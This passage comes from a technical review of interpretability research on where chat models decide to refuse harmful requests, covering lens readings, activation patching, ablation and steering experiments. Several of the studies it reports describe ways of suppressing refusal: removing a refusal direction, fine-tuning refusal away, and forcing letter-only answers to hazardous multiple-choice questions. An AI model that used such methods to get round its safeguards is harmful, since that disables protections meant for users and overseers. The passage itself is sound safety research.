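More than a quarter of that last 5.31 comes from the harmless request, where the prediction moved towards "Sure" and "Here". A large figure in the late layers therefore reflects both compliance with harmless requests and refusal of harmful ones.

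### Attention, MLPs and the last quarter of the network

Weng and colleagues studied 18 pairs of pretrained and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters. They took the requests from JailbreakBench, which pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one that has a similar sentence structure.

To measure recognition, the researchers trained probes on 70 of these matched pairs and tested them on the other 30. They separately probed the vectors that attention and the MLP add to the residual stream. Attention's additions had the higher average AUC in all 36 models, and the gap was largest in the early layers. The researchers also probed the residual stream before and after each addition. For example, if the AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.86 after attention's addition and stayed at 0.86 after the MLP's, attention would have made the requests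 easier to separate and the MLP would not, even if the MLP's own output differed between harmful and harmless requests. In the models tested, attention raised the AUC, mostly in early layers, while the MLPs left it nearly unchanged or lowered it slightly.

The architecture explains some of this, because only attention can bring information about the request to the decision position. The results for refusal words are more informative, because either attention or the MLPs could in principle have written those words.

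Further training changed recognition little, but it increased the MLPs' net refusal writing in all 18 pairs and attention's in only 12. It also raised the median share of the MLPs' positive refusal writing that came from the final quarter of the layers, from 23.01 per cent in the pretrained models to 63.86 per cent in the chat models. An even spread across layers would give about 25 per cent, so this writing was not concentrated at the end in the pretrained models.

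To check whether the MLPs in chat models have larger effects on all words, Weng and colleagues replaced the refusal and compliance tokens with 16 control lists of the same size. The MLPs' positive writing on the real lists was 1.10 times the median for the control lists in the pretrained models and 4.20 times in the chat models. They also tried other refusal vocabularies on three chat models, including lists drawn from the first words of each model's own answers. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and vocabulary, the last layer made the largest positive MLP contribution.

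The late concentration is less secure than the overall increase, however. In the main comparison, the chat models received their chat template and the pretrained models did not. For six pairs, Weng and colleagues repeated the measurement with identical plain text for both models, ending in "Assistant response:". The chat model's MLPs still wrote more refusal in every pair, but the final quarter's share rose in only two:

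| Model | Final quarter's share before further training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.41% | 22.60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.47% | 79.36% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.71% | 21.52% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 49.52% | 43.16% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.29% | 60.81% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.34% | 15.32% |

The layer at which refusal words appear thus seems to depend heavily on the text around the request. It would be odd if the layer at which the model decides varied in the same way, though nobody has ruled that out.

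The largest contribution need not be the first, either. In each of eight chat models, Weng and colleagues identified the layers where attention's additions best separated harmful from harmless requests. They then looked for the first sustained run of layers that continued past these and in which the MLPs promoted refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, harm was most readable at layers 11 to 13, and the MLPs promoted refusal at layers 14 to 18. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, harm was most readable at layers 18 to 23, and the refusal run covered layers 28 to 31. Qwen3-14B was an outlier, with harm most readable in the last two of its 40 layers and the selected refusal run in the last one. The refusal score in Llama therefore starts responding to harm before the halfway point, even when most of the rise comes later.

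Weng and colleagues' interventions provide evidence that attention's early additions affect what the MLPs add later. In models that reason before answering, the additions that promote refusal are strongest where the visible answer begins.

### When "sorry" becomes the top word

A more direct reading follows the words of a refusal. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) wanted to preserve a model's refusals when its words are sampled more randomly. Their method identifies a refusal from the first few words of the answer, and they examined the layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to understand why so few words are enough.

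The researchers took 17 refusals of harmful requests, all beginning "I'm sorry, but I", and applied the logit lens at the position that predicts "sorry". The word first ranked top at layer 22 of 28, in 14 of the refusals, and had ranked first in all 17 by layer 23. They also tracked the next word after "but I", which was "cannot" or the start of "can't" or "don't". It ranked first in 10 refusals at layer 22 and in 15 at the last layer.

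But by the time the model predicts "sorry", it has already produced "I'm". Of this model's 91 refusals of harmful JailbreakBench requests, 87 began with "I'm sorry, but I". The logit-lens reading therefore shows late layers completing a stock phrase, two forward passes after the decision position. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't identify a causal decision point.

They also report that the refusal is present before the model writes it. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUC of 0.992 to 0.996 in seven models. This shows that the refusal can be predicted before the response begins, but not that it can be predicted at an earlier layer. The probe they selected for Qwen2.5-7B used layer 22, the same layer where "sorry" starts to rank first. An earlier layer might have done almost as well, since they picked the layer with the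 lowest error on held-out prompts. The probe could also have scored well partly by detecting harm, because its training prompts included both harmful and harmless requests.

### Multiple-choice questions

Even a model that usually refuses questions on dangerous subjects sometimes answers them. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* using WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They gave the questions to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in the original form, with an instruction to reply with only a letter, and in an open-ended form without the answer options. They gave Llama each open-ended question ten times so they could sort the questions by how often it refused.

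The tuned lens tracked the probability of "I" in Llama. It is a poor sign of refusal in general, but "I" worked well here because it began 99.5 per cent of Llama's refusals of the open-ended questions and only 1.7 per cent of its other answers.

In the open-ended form, the probability of "I" rose gradually from about layer 11 to layer 25 of 32. It rose further for questions that Llama refused at least six times out of ten than for those it never refused. In the multiple-choice form, the probability of "I" stayed near zero at every layer, even for the questions that Llama refused most often when they were open-ended. The probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18. Qwen3-8B showed the same contrast. The letter emerged between layers 22 and 25, while the open-ended refusals built up from layer 16 to layer 35.

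This looks like evidence against an override, in which the middle layers would favour refusal before later layers replaced it with a letter, but the lens might have missed one. Epifantsev and colleagues trained a separate tuned lens for each format. A lens trained on multiple-choice prompts learns to reproduce outputs that are almost always letters, so it will give "I" almost no probability at any layer and might not show a refusal that formed at layer 12 and vanished by layer 20. Applying the lens trained on open-ended questions to the multiple-choice ones would be worth trying.

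A measurement that doesn't use the lens supports their reading better. At layer 11 of Llama, the states for frequently refused questions had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with a refusal direction when the questions were open-ended, but only 0.035 to 0.038 when the same questions were multiple-choice. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03. Little refusal seems to have formed by that layer for the multiple-choice questions, so later layers had little to override. The difference between formats was much smaller in Qwen.

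The letter-only instruction caused most of the effect. When Llama saw frequently refused questions with their options but without the instruction, it still gave "I" a probability of about 0.5. Adding the instruction cut this to about 0.05. The researchers also switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most directly to the scores of the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, while that of "I" rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers changed little. The letter and the refusal therefore compete to some extent in Llama, but switching off these heads brought back only a small part of the refusal, and in Qwen it didn't bring refusal back.

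### Whether late words mean a late decision

The model may decide to refuse before layer 22, even though "sorry" rises at that layer. The four-layer example can show how. Give each state one more entry, d, that has no effect on the scores of the four words. Suppose layer 2 sets d to 1 for the harmful request and to 0 for the harmless one, and the MLP in layer 4 turns d = 1 into a large push towards "I". Changing what the model has read of the request after layer 2 then makes no difference, so the commitment depth is 2. Yet R is −0.62 at that depth, which favours compliance, and nearly all of its rise comes at layer 4.

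Suppose instead that layer 2 stores nothing, and layer 4 attends back to the request tokens and computes the decision from them. The table of scores could be the same, so the scores alone can't distinguish the two models.

Real models have plenty of room for an entry like d. A state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, while the refusal score depends on the scores of 16 tokens. Almost any change to the state alters the score of some token, but a change that raises the scores of refusal and compliance words equally does not change R, and a later layer can still respond to that change.

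The multiple-choice results are close to a real example, though with letters instead of refusals. In Llama, the tuned lens could predict the correct letter from the state by layers 15 to 18, before most of the direct writing to the letters' scores, which came from heads in layers 24 to 31. In Sarvam-30B, adding the harmfulness direction produced far more refusals at layer 8 than at layer 14, which suggests that refusal could also be predictable before most of the direct writing.

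The opposite mistake is also possible, because the top-ranked word at an early layer may not be the top-ranked word at the last. Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop in which philosophy students tried the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B. One student entered the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank highly at several layers, but the top result at the last layer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". "Sorry" could similarly rank first at layer 15 and be replaced by another word by the last layer.

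Both mistakes are possible because a lens only observes the states, and finding the commitment depth takes an intervention.

### Lens results that would count against persistence

Persistence is compatible with a late rise in refusal words, but a reversal would be evidence against it. Suppose that at the decision position refusal words lead clearly from layer 15 to layer 28 of 32, compliance words then overtake them, and the model goes on to answer the request. If this happened on many harmful requests, it would suggest that the top layers had overridden a refusal. The early lead would have to be absent on harmless requests, since otherwise it could be the bias that Belrose and colleagues measured.

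The researcher would also have to read the whole answer. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled many responses to harmful requests from two models that reason before they answer. The vast majority opened with words like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused. In such a model, the most likely first token could change from "I" to "Okay" in the top layers without any change in whether the model will refuse.

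It would also be evidence against persistence if the readings for refused and accepted requests separated only in the late layers. To test this, a researcher could collect about equally blatant harmful requests, some of which the model refuses and some of which it answers, and train a tuned lens on a similar mixture. A late separation in the logit lens would be weak evidence, because the decision might be stored earlier in a form that the output step doesn't use. The tuned lens is trained to find whatever predicts the output. If its readings for the two groups were identical up to layer 25 and then split, the outcome was probably not settled before then, although it could have been present in a form that a linear correction can't extract.

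The open-ended curves that Epifantsev and colleagues report come closest to this test. In Llama, the curves for frequently refused and never refused questions begin to separate at about layer 11, early enough to fit the hypothesis. But the two groups contain different questions, so part of the early gap may reflect how dangerous the questions are. The refusal word also keeps gaining probability until about layer 25. Each curve averages over many questions, so it can't show whether the outcome for any one of them was settled at layer 11, at layer 25 or somewhere in between.

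## Activation patching and the layer at which refusal becomes fixed

Activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run into another, tests whether that state affects the answer at a given depth.

### How a patch works

Take a matched pair, such as a request to explain how to break into a neighbour's house and a request to explain how to secure one. The researcher runs the model on the harmful request and saves the residual stream at every layer and position. This is the donor run. The harmless request is the recipient, and the researcher runs the model on it once to get its refusal score R. Then the researcher repeats the harmless run, pauses it after a chosen layer, overwrites the state at one position with the donor's state from the same layer and position, and lets the later layers finish. The usual measure is the share of the difference between the two runs that the patch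 recovers:

share = (R patched − R recipient) / (R donor − R recipient)

If R is −3 for the harmless request, 5 for the harmful one and 1 after the patch, the share is 4/8, or 0.5. A share of 0 means the patch left the score unchanged, and a share of 1 means the score matches the donor's. The share doesn't measure how far the answer itself has changed. In this example R crosses zero at a share of 0.375, so at 0.5 the model already favours refusal words.

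Patching activations from the harmful run into the harmless run tests whether they are enough to cause a refusal, while patching in the other direction tests whether refusal still depends on them. The results can differ because a model may have several mechanisms that can each cause refusal on their own. The second test bears more directly on the hypothesis, because a model that carries its judgement forward should still refuse after losing the information that led to that judgement.

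### Which positions to patch

If a patch replaces the states at all positions after a given layer, the later layers receive nothing from the recipient run, so they compute the first answer token exactly as in the donor run. The share is therefore 1 at every layer, whatever the mechanism.

A patch at the decision position alone is more useful, but its results at both ends of the network are also predictable. Before the first layer, both runs have the same template marker at that position, so the patch changes nothing. After the last layer, the output step uses only this state, so the patch always transfers the donor's first word. A large effect in the last layers would therefore appear in any transformer, including one whose decision was fixed at layer 5, so the informative layer is the one where the transfer begins.

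Even that layer may come before the decision. Suppose that in a four-layer model, layer 1 processes the request's words, layer 2 copies the harmfulness information to the decision position, layer 3 turns it into a decision and stores it separately, and layer 4 writes the refusal. Moving states from the harmful run into the harmless one would give these shares:

| Patch after layer | All positions | Request tokens | Decision position | Only the harmfulness information at the decision position |
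|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The commitment depth is 3, but transfer at the decision position begins after layer 2, because the patch carries the information from which layer 3 will make the decision. Only the last column locates the commitment correctly. (Swapping the request tokens tests something else, which is whether later layers go back to them.)

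Real models don't keep harmfulness in a labelled compartment, so the researcher has to pick a direction v, of length 1, and patch only the part of the state that lies along it:

h' = h + (v · (h donor − h)) v

Patching h = (2, 3) along the direction v = (1, 0) with a donor state of (5, 7) gives (5, 3), because only the first coordinate is replaced. The patch works only if the later layers use v, and they may not use a direction that a probe finds.

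A layer-by-layer profile of the prompt's final token alone may also miss a refusal signal that is still at an earlier token. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) found that refusal was most actively constructed at the token just after what it calls the request's semantic anchor. It therefore compared patches at that token with patches at the final token, using 160 pairs of prompts in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B.

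### Refusal without the harmful task

*Refusal mechanisms* describes some of the first patching experiments on refusal, which researchers in Berkeley's SPAR mentorship programme ran in 2023 on Llama-2-7b-chat, a 32-layer model. Each request was "Tell me how to make a" followed by one of 16 harmful or 16 harmless objects. The researchers padded the prompts so that every object ended at the same position, and measured refusal as the model's score for "Sorry" minus its score for "Sure".

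The researchers then copied states from harmful runs into harmless ones at each layer and position. Early patches at the object's own position worked because they changed the requested object from a pie to a bomb. Late patches at the last position worked because they replaced the output. Surprisingly, patches at a bracket in the template's closing marker also affected the score between layers 5 and 15. When the researchers replaced the bracket's state at layer 9, the model refused to explain how to make a pie. The refusal still mentioned the pie, so the patch had transferred the refusal but not the harmful task.

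Most of this signal came from attention in layers 5 to 10, and the researchers narrowed it to six attention heads. When they copied those heads' outputs from a harmful run, the model warned against illegal ingredients and then suggested classic pies. Doubling the heads' contribution produced a plain refusal.

In the reverse patch, the six heads received their harmless-run outputs during a harmful request, and the model still refused strongly. It also refused strongly when the researchers switched the heads off. The heads can cause a refusal, but the model doesn't need them to refuse, so a map of the places where harmful states trigger refusal is a poor guide to where an ordinary refusal comes from.

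The single case from Li and Harris shows a similar separation. They patched a state from a harmful run into a harmless one, and the resulting security tutorial opened with something like a refusal. The refusal gave way after a sentence, probably because the patch changed only that one state and every later token could still draw on the original request. The patched state came from layer 16 of 32, and it could have held either a finished decision or information about harmfulness that the upper 16 layers turned into a refusal.

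### Removing harm from Llama, OLMo and Qwen

Reblitz-Richardson's *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* comes closer to separating these two possibilities, because it includes the removal test at several depths. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, with 32 layers each, and Qwen2.5-7B, with 28. The requests came in closely worded pairs, one harmful and one harmless, such as a plan to embezzle an employer's funds and a plan to handle them honestly. Patches exchanged content between the two runs in each pair, adding harmful content to the harmless request's run and removing it from the harmful request's run. The experiments mostly measured how far the internal state at the decision position moved along a refusal direction, and that state can move without changing the model's answer.

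Reblitz-Richardson took the main measurements at one middle layer per model, called the read layer. This was layer 16 in Llama and OLMo and layer 14 in Qwen. The Llama tests used 36 twins, graded finely enough that the model refused between 40 and 70 per cent of the time, which left room for the refusal rate to rise or fall.

| Patch in Llama-3.1-8B | Layer | Effect on refusal | 95 per cent interval |
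|---|---|---|---|
| Adding harm | 16 | +0.142 | +0.086 to +0.212 |
| Removing harm | 16 | −0.014 | −0.084 to +0.052 |
| Removing harm | 14 | −0.20 | excludes 0 |
| Removing harm | 12 | −0.11 | excludes 0 |
| Removing harm | 8 | −0.12 | excludes 0 |

At layer 16, adding harm had an effect in a consistent direction in 81 per cent of cases, while removing it did so in 51 per cent, no better than chance. Since removal still worked at layer 14, Reblitz-Richardson concluded that refusal becomes fixed in Llama before layer 16. The paper calls this early, although it is about halfway through the network.

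The interval for removal at layer 16 rules out an effect as large as those at layers 8 and 12, but not an effect of −0.08. The effect sizes also depend on the test, since a fuller set of measurements at layer 12 gave −0.57 instead of −0.11. The change from a clear effect at layers 8 and 12 to no detectable effect at layer 16 is easier to trust than any single figure.

Adding harm at layer 16 still had an effect, which is a harder problem for the hypothesis. If Llama had finished judging the request by then, neither patch should have changed anything. One possible explanation for both results is that the later layers increase refusal when they detect harm but don't reduce it when they detect none. A refusal would then be fixed by about layer 15, as the hypothesis requires, but later layers could still re-evaluate the request and turn a decision to comply into a refusal, at least for borderline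 requests like these.

The other two models still responded to the removal of harm at their read layers. The effect in OLMo was −0.62. In Qwen, on 19 twins, removing harm gave −2.70 and adding it gave +0.68. The Qwen measurements used rescaled states, so effect sizes can't be compared across models. These results set only a lower limit on the commitment depth. OLMo and Qwen commit at or after the middle of the network, and it could be one layer later or a dozen.

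The OLMo result needs particular caution. On requests graded by the severity of the user's intent, OLMo refused only about 17 per cent even at the highest level, compared with nine in ten for Llama. It refused more often, around 60 per cent of the time, on other collections of harmful requests. But when a model mostly complies, there are few refusals in which to observe the layer where refusal becomes fixed, and the evidence that OLMo commits late comes only from the internal measurement.

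### A difference that came from measuring too late

Llama and OLMo at first seemed to differ in another way. Reblitz-Richardson compared the two directions of patching with an asymmetry score:

A = (|effect of adding| − |effect of removing|) / (|effect of adding| + |effect of removing|)

The score A is 1 if only adding harm has an effect, −1 if only removing it does, and 0 if the two effects are equal in size. For Llama at layer 16, A = (0.142 − 0.014) / (0.142 + 0.014) = 0.82, which was 1.03 higher than the score for OLMo at its own read layer. Refusal seemed to work like a latch in Llama, easy to trigger and impossible to release, but not in OLMo.

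At layer 12, most of that difference disappeared. Llama scored −0.28, with an interval from −0.47 to +0.03, and OLMo scored −0.54, with an interval from −0.81 to −0.32. The gap shrank to 0.26 and the intervals overlapped. Layer 16 falls at a different stage of the computation in each model, after refusal becomes fixed in Llama but before it does in OLMo. Someone who patched only at layer 16 would have concluded that Llama never responds to the removal of harm.

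Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, lists this as one of six measurement failures and recommends reporting the depth of every such patch relative to the layer at which the model's decision becomes fixed. That is sensible, but it requires finding that layer first, and choosing layer 12 from the range where removal worked was a judgement call. The note also describes patches whose outcome is already at its ceiling. If a model is nearly certain to refuse, more harm can't raise its refusal any further, and the measured effects are positive or negative without a pattern. Borderline twins like those used for Llama avoid this problem.

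The definition of "harm" also matters. For OLMo, Reblitz-Richardson also patched only selected directions instead of everything that differed between the twins. The full patch moved refusal by −0.083. A patch along the harmfulness direction alone moved it by −0.026, less than a third as much, and a patch along three random directions had almost no effect. On 42 twins, a patch along 16 directions that represent moral content reproduced only about 24 per cent of the full effect on refusal, but 66 per cent of the effect on the model's moral judgements. Most of what refusal depends on in OLMo therefore lies outside both the harmfulness direction and these 16 directions. An experimenter who removed only the harmfulness direction and saw refusal survive could easily conclude that refusal becomes fixed at an earlier layer than it does.

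In Llama, by contrast, patching only the moral content at layer 12 reproduced 85 per cent of the effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that refusal may become fixed earlier in models where it depends more on this content. That remains a guess, because there are so few models and they differ in size, training and family all at once.

### How training changes the profile

The models above came from different developers and were trained differently. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, controlled for more of these differences. They took pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and used three methods to train each one to refuse. The first, supervised fine-tuning, taught the model to imitate suitable answers. The second added written reasoning about whether the request was safe. The third, ORPO, used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For 256 pairs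 of prompts, they then moved states from the harmless run into the harmful run and computed the recovered share at each layer.

The largest effects came in late layers for every model and every method. This is expected, because patching near the output transfers the behaviour automatically, so the peaks don't show where a decision occurs. The pattern across layers before the peak varied more. In Llama, after supervised fine-tuning or ORPO, the effect fell to its lowest point at layer 12 and then rose gradually. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as recognition in the early layers, with refusal taking over from about layer 16.

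The curve has another possible explanation. In eight of the nine trained models, patches already had a positive effect at the first layer, where the decision position holds little more than a template marker. The patches may therefore have replaced part of the request. If so, the high values at the two ends could come from swapping the request in early layers and the output in late ones, as in the Llama-2 experiments. The dip would fall where neither swap works fully. It would then reflect information moving between positions, and the refusal decision might start elsewhere.

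The same researchers patched individual attention heads and MLPs. An attention head in layer 30 of Llama suppressed refusal under all three methods, most strongly after supervised fine-tuning (−0.33) and least after ORPO (−0.15). In the version trained with reasoning, the MLP in layer 31 strongly promoted refusal (+0.90), while the MLP in the same layer of Qwen's reasoning version suppressed it (−0.36). Late components can therefore promote or suppress refusal, as Kompella and Mahajan found in the last layer of Sarvam-30B, and training affects which they do. However, this part of the search covered only the five layers with the largest effects in each model, so it was bound to favour late components.

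### Patching between two versions of a model

Patching can also copy activations between two versions of a model running on the same request. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* with six models that had stopped refusing after further training. One layer at a time, they replaced the altered model's full state with the original model's, both while it processed the prompt and at every step of the answer. Replacing the full state is informative because the altered model's remaining layers still process it, so the patch guarantees the original model's answer only at the last layer.

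Refusal returned in a step instead of rising gradually with depth. In four of the six models, the step came roughly halfway up the network. It came about two thirds of the way up in Qwen2.5-14B and after about 40 of 48 layers in Yi-1.5-9B. The step is some evidence against a gradual build-up. A score that builds up gradually could also flip a single answer suddenly, but different requests would then tend to flip at different layers, which would smooth the average.

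In Llama-3.1-8B, the step fell at about layers 15 to 17, close to where removing harm stopped working in Reblitz-Richardson's experiments. Weng and colleagues had found sustained writing of refusal across layers 14 to 18 of the same model. These experiments measure different things, and their agreement is the best evidence so far that something decisive happens in this model's middle layers.

The mid-network state leads to refusal only if the layers above it have weights that respond to it in the right way, so those layers may do more than carry the result forward. Lee and colleagues found that further training could remove refusal even when it left the lower layers unchanged. In Llama, the layer at which the original state restored refusal then moved up to 27 or 28. These findings are still compatible with the decision persisting through the layers of the original model.

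*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) used a similar method to study human preferences in general. Chaudhury copied states from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B into its pretrained version, using 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The patches had most of their effect around layer 8 of 16 and little near either end. The small late effect is puzzling, because replacing the whole state at the last layer should make the pretrained model's output nearly the same as the tuned model's. Either the patches covered only part of the state, or the mid-layer patches shifted the preference further than the tuning itself did. In both cases, the peak at layer 8 is weak evidence for a decision in the middle of the network.

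### Controls

Patching moves information but also disturbs the network, and a disturbed chat model may refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. The simplest control is a self-patch, which copies a run's state back into the same run. The output should not change, and if it does, the code has probably put the state at the wrong layer or position. Li and Harris did this at layer 16 and got exactly the original answer.

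A model's refusals can change between runs even without patching. When Nguyen and colleagues ran one of their Gemma models twice under matched settings, 18 of 256 harmless prompts (7 per cent) switched from refusal to compliance. A patching effect of a few per cent in that model could therefore be noise.

Another control replaces the state with a random vector of the same magnitude. Li and Harris used this to rule out the size of the disturbance as the cause of the refusal-like opening they observed. But real states occupy a small part of the space of possible vectors, and a random one may be meaningless to later layers.

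A state from an unrelated harmless prompt is a stricter control, because it is a normal state that does not represent harm. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, patching in such a state left refusal close to its unpatched level, while patching in the original model's state for the same request restored refusal. The control overturned a result in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), where a full-state patch seemed to restore refusal in 100 per cent of cases. A harmless state did the same, which means that the disruption from patching was causing the refusals.

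A patch may pass all these checks and still change behaviour that nobody measured. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) studied such side effects. It uses the term "activation patching" for methods that steer the model by adding or adjusting directions, rather than by copying states between runs. For each of 50 harmful requests that a model had answered, the researchers generated ten harmless neighbours, five with the same structure and five with the same alarming words. One method, CAST, adds a refusal direction only when the model's internal state meets a condition. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.07 points and cut the share of harmless neighbours that the model would answer from 97.1 to 70.8 per cent.

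It would also be useful to include harmless requests with the same sentence structure as the harmful ones in patching experiments. If patching along a supposed harmfulness direction makes the model refuse these requests too, the direction probably represents more than harm, and the layer where patching stops having an effect may not be where the model decides whether a request is harmful.

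## Removing and adding the refusal signal at different layers

Patching a whole state transfers everything in it, including the request's topic. Ablation and steering change the state along only one direction. Ablation sets the state's component along that direction to zero, while steering adds a multiple of the direction to the state.

### Necessity and sufficiency at one depth

As with patching, removing a direction tests whether refusal depends on it (necessity), and adding it to harmless requests tests whether it is enough to cause refusal (sufficiency). One can hold without the other, as with the six attention heads in Llama-2.

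Removing or adding the refusal direction at a single layer makes each test more specific. Removing it at layer 10, for example, tests whether the later layers need the signal and can't rebuild it. Adding it there tests whether the later layers still respond to it.

Suppose a four-layer model refuses whenever its refusal signal is above 3 at the output. In one version, layer 2 writes a signal of 4 and the residual stream carries it to the output. In the other, layers 2 and 3 each compute a refusal signal of 4 from the request and write it to the residual stream.

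| Signal removed after | Output signal, one layer writes | Output signal, two layers write |
|---|---|---|
| No layer | 4 (refuses) | 8 (refuses) |
| Layer 2 only | 0 (answers) | 4 (refuses) |
| Layer 3 only | 0 (answers) | 0 (answers) |
| Every layer | 0 (answers) | 0 (answers) |
| Every layer except 2 | 0 (answers) | 0 (answers) |

Only the removal after layer 2 alone tells the two versions apart. Most of the well-known experiments removed the signal at every layer.

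### One direction in 13 models

Much of this research builds on a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, who found a single direction in each of 13 chat models that passed both the removal and addition tests. Removing it at every layer and token position sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful requests. Adding it at one layer, at every token position, made the models refuse harmless requests. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. That explanation might reflect a judgement that yoga is harmful, or only the usual wording of a refusal.

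Removing the direction at every layer can't show where the model computes the decision, because this erases the signal at every depth. The result would be the same whether layer 5 alone wrote the signal or twenty layers wrote it between layers 5 and 25. Adding the direction at one layer does test a particular depth, but it shows only that later layers can turn the signal into a refusal, not that they normally depend on getting it from that layer.

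Describing refusal as a single direction also turned out to be too simple. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for eleven kinds of refusal in two models. The directions differed, but steering along any of them affected the refusal rate about equally. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused.

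### Leaving out the strongest layer

A July 2026 replication on Llama-3.1-8B tested each of the model's 32 layers and found the strongest effect at layer 12. Removing layer 12's direction throughout the network reversed refusal on 97 of 100 harmful requests. Removing each layer's own direction from that layer also reversed 97, and repeating this for every layer except 12 reversed 98. The differences are within the error of the keyword list used to count refusals, which had misclassified some compliant answers as refusals because they contained words like "illegal".

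This result could arise because many layers can produce refusal separately or because a single signal is copied forward, as the last row of the table shows. If layer 12 wrote the only refusal signal, the removal at layer 13 would delete the copy. This requires the two layers' directions to be similar, which is likely because the residual stream carries most of its contents from one layer to the next.

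Removing the signal at a single layer is more informative. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) did this at a layer near the middle of each of four models. They then looked for the attention parts and MLPs in earlier layers that had written the signal. Removing it from the outputs of only 28 to 48 per cent of these parts reproduced 88 to 101 per cent of the single-layer effect. Removing it from all the other parts did almost nothing in Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4-mini, but had a noticeable effect in Qwen3-4B and Mistral Small. So the signal seems to come from a group of parts spread over several layers, with some redundancy in two of the models.

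A single removal near the middle worked, which is also some evidence that later layers don't rebuild the refusal on their own. It isn't conclusive, because Siu and colleagues chose the layer where removal worked best. They also removed the direction at every token position, so it was missing from the request tokens that a later layer might attend to.

Other experiments suggest redundancy in how models produce refusals. In small models, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* found no single head or layer that refusal needed, apart from the input layer, where removal disrupted the model generally. In Llama-3.1-8B, *CircuitSteer* (2026) reports that steering against refusal at layer 20 alone left the refusal rate at 92 per cent, compared with 89 per cent without steering, while a change spread over several layers had a large effect. Layer 20 comes after layers 15 to 17, where restoring the original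 model's state had brought refusal back. Refusal may therefore already be determined by layer 20, in a form that this direction no longer controls.

The direction itself may also have been poor. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared two places in the network, one where steering seemed to work and one where it seemed to fail. The results were statistically indistinguishable when the same direction was used in both, so the failure came from the direction estimated at one place, not the place itself. A layer sweep that estimates a new direction at every layer has the same problem, because it changes both the depth of the intervention and the quality of the direction. Using one direction throughout doesn't fully solve this, since the network may represent refusal along different directions at different depths.

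In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a classifier could separate the two kinds of request at layers 0 to 2 with 65 to 88 per cent accuracy, but steering at those layers had no useful effect. At layers 8 to 15, the classifier separated them well and steering had a strong effect. The early layers contain some information about the kind of request, but apparently not yet in a form that the rest of the network uses to refuse.

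### Adding harm to Sarvam-30B

Kompella and Mahajan tried to restore refusals that Sarvam-30B should have given. The table shows the logit-lens readings for refusal words from their single-pass test, in which they added a harmfulness direction at layer 10 of 19. The readings are natural logarithms of probability, so an increase of 1 multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

| Layer | Without the addition | With the addition | Difference |
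|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.05 | −4.35 | +1.70 |
| 12 | −10.60 | −8.98 | +1.62 |
| 14 | −17.51 | −16.89 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −38.39 | −39.70 | −1.31 |

They describe the effect as fading within about two layers, though most of it remains at layer 12 and the large drop comes between layers 12 and 14. Adding the refusal signal at every generated token produced the 65 per cent refusal rate given in the first section (interval 50 to 78 per cent). A random direction of the same size made the model refuse about 13 per cent of harmless requests, and the harmfulness direction only 4 per cent.

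In the layer sweep from the first section, the refusal rate was 87 per cent at layer 5, 93 per cent at layer 8, 80 per cent at layer 10 and 29 per cent at layer 14. Layer 10 gave only 65 per cent in the main experiment, so a gap of 15 points between layers could be noise. The fall from 80 to 29 per cent between layers 10 and 14 is too large to dismiss as noise.

But the researchers added the signal at the same strength at every layer. At layer 10, the addition was about 27 per cent of the state's usual length. States usually grow longer with depth, and if they do here, the same addition is a smaller disturbance at layer 14. This could explain part of the fall. Repeating the sweep with the addition scaled to the typical length of each layer's state would show whether it does.

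The late layers still have a large influence on refusal words. Kompella and Mahajan used gradients to estimate how much each part of Sarvam-30B contributed to these words. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, so most of its layers contain many small MLPs, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. In the last layer, the experts contributed +9.5 and attention contributed −8.9, while all the other layers were close to zero. The results were similar in Qwen3-30B-A3B, another MoE model, where the experts in the last layer contributed +10.2 and attention at layer 40 contributed −10.2.

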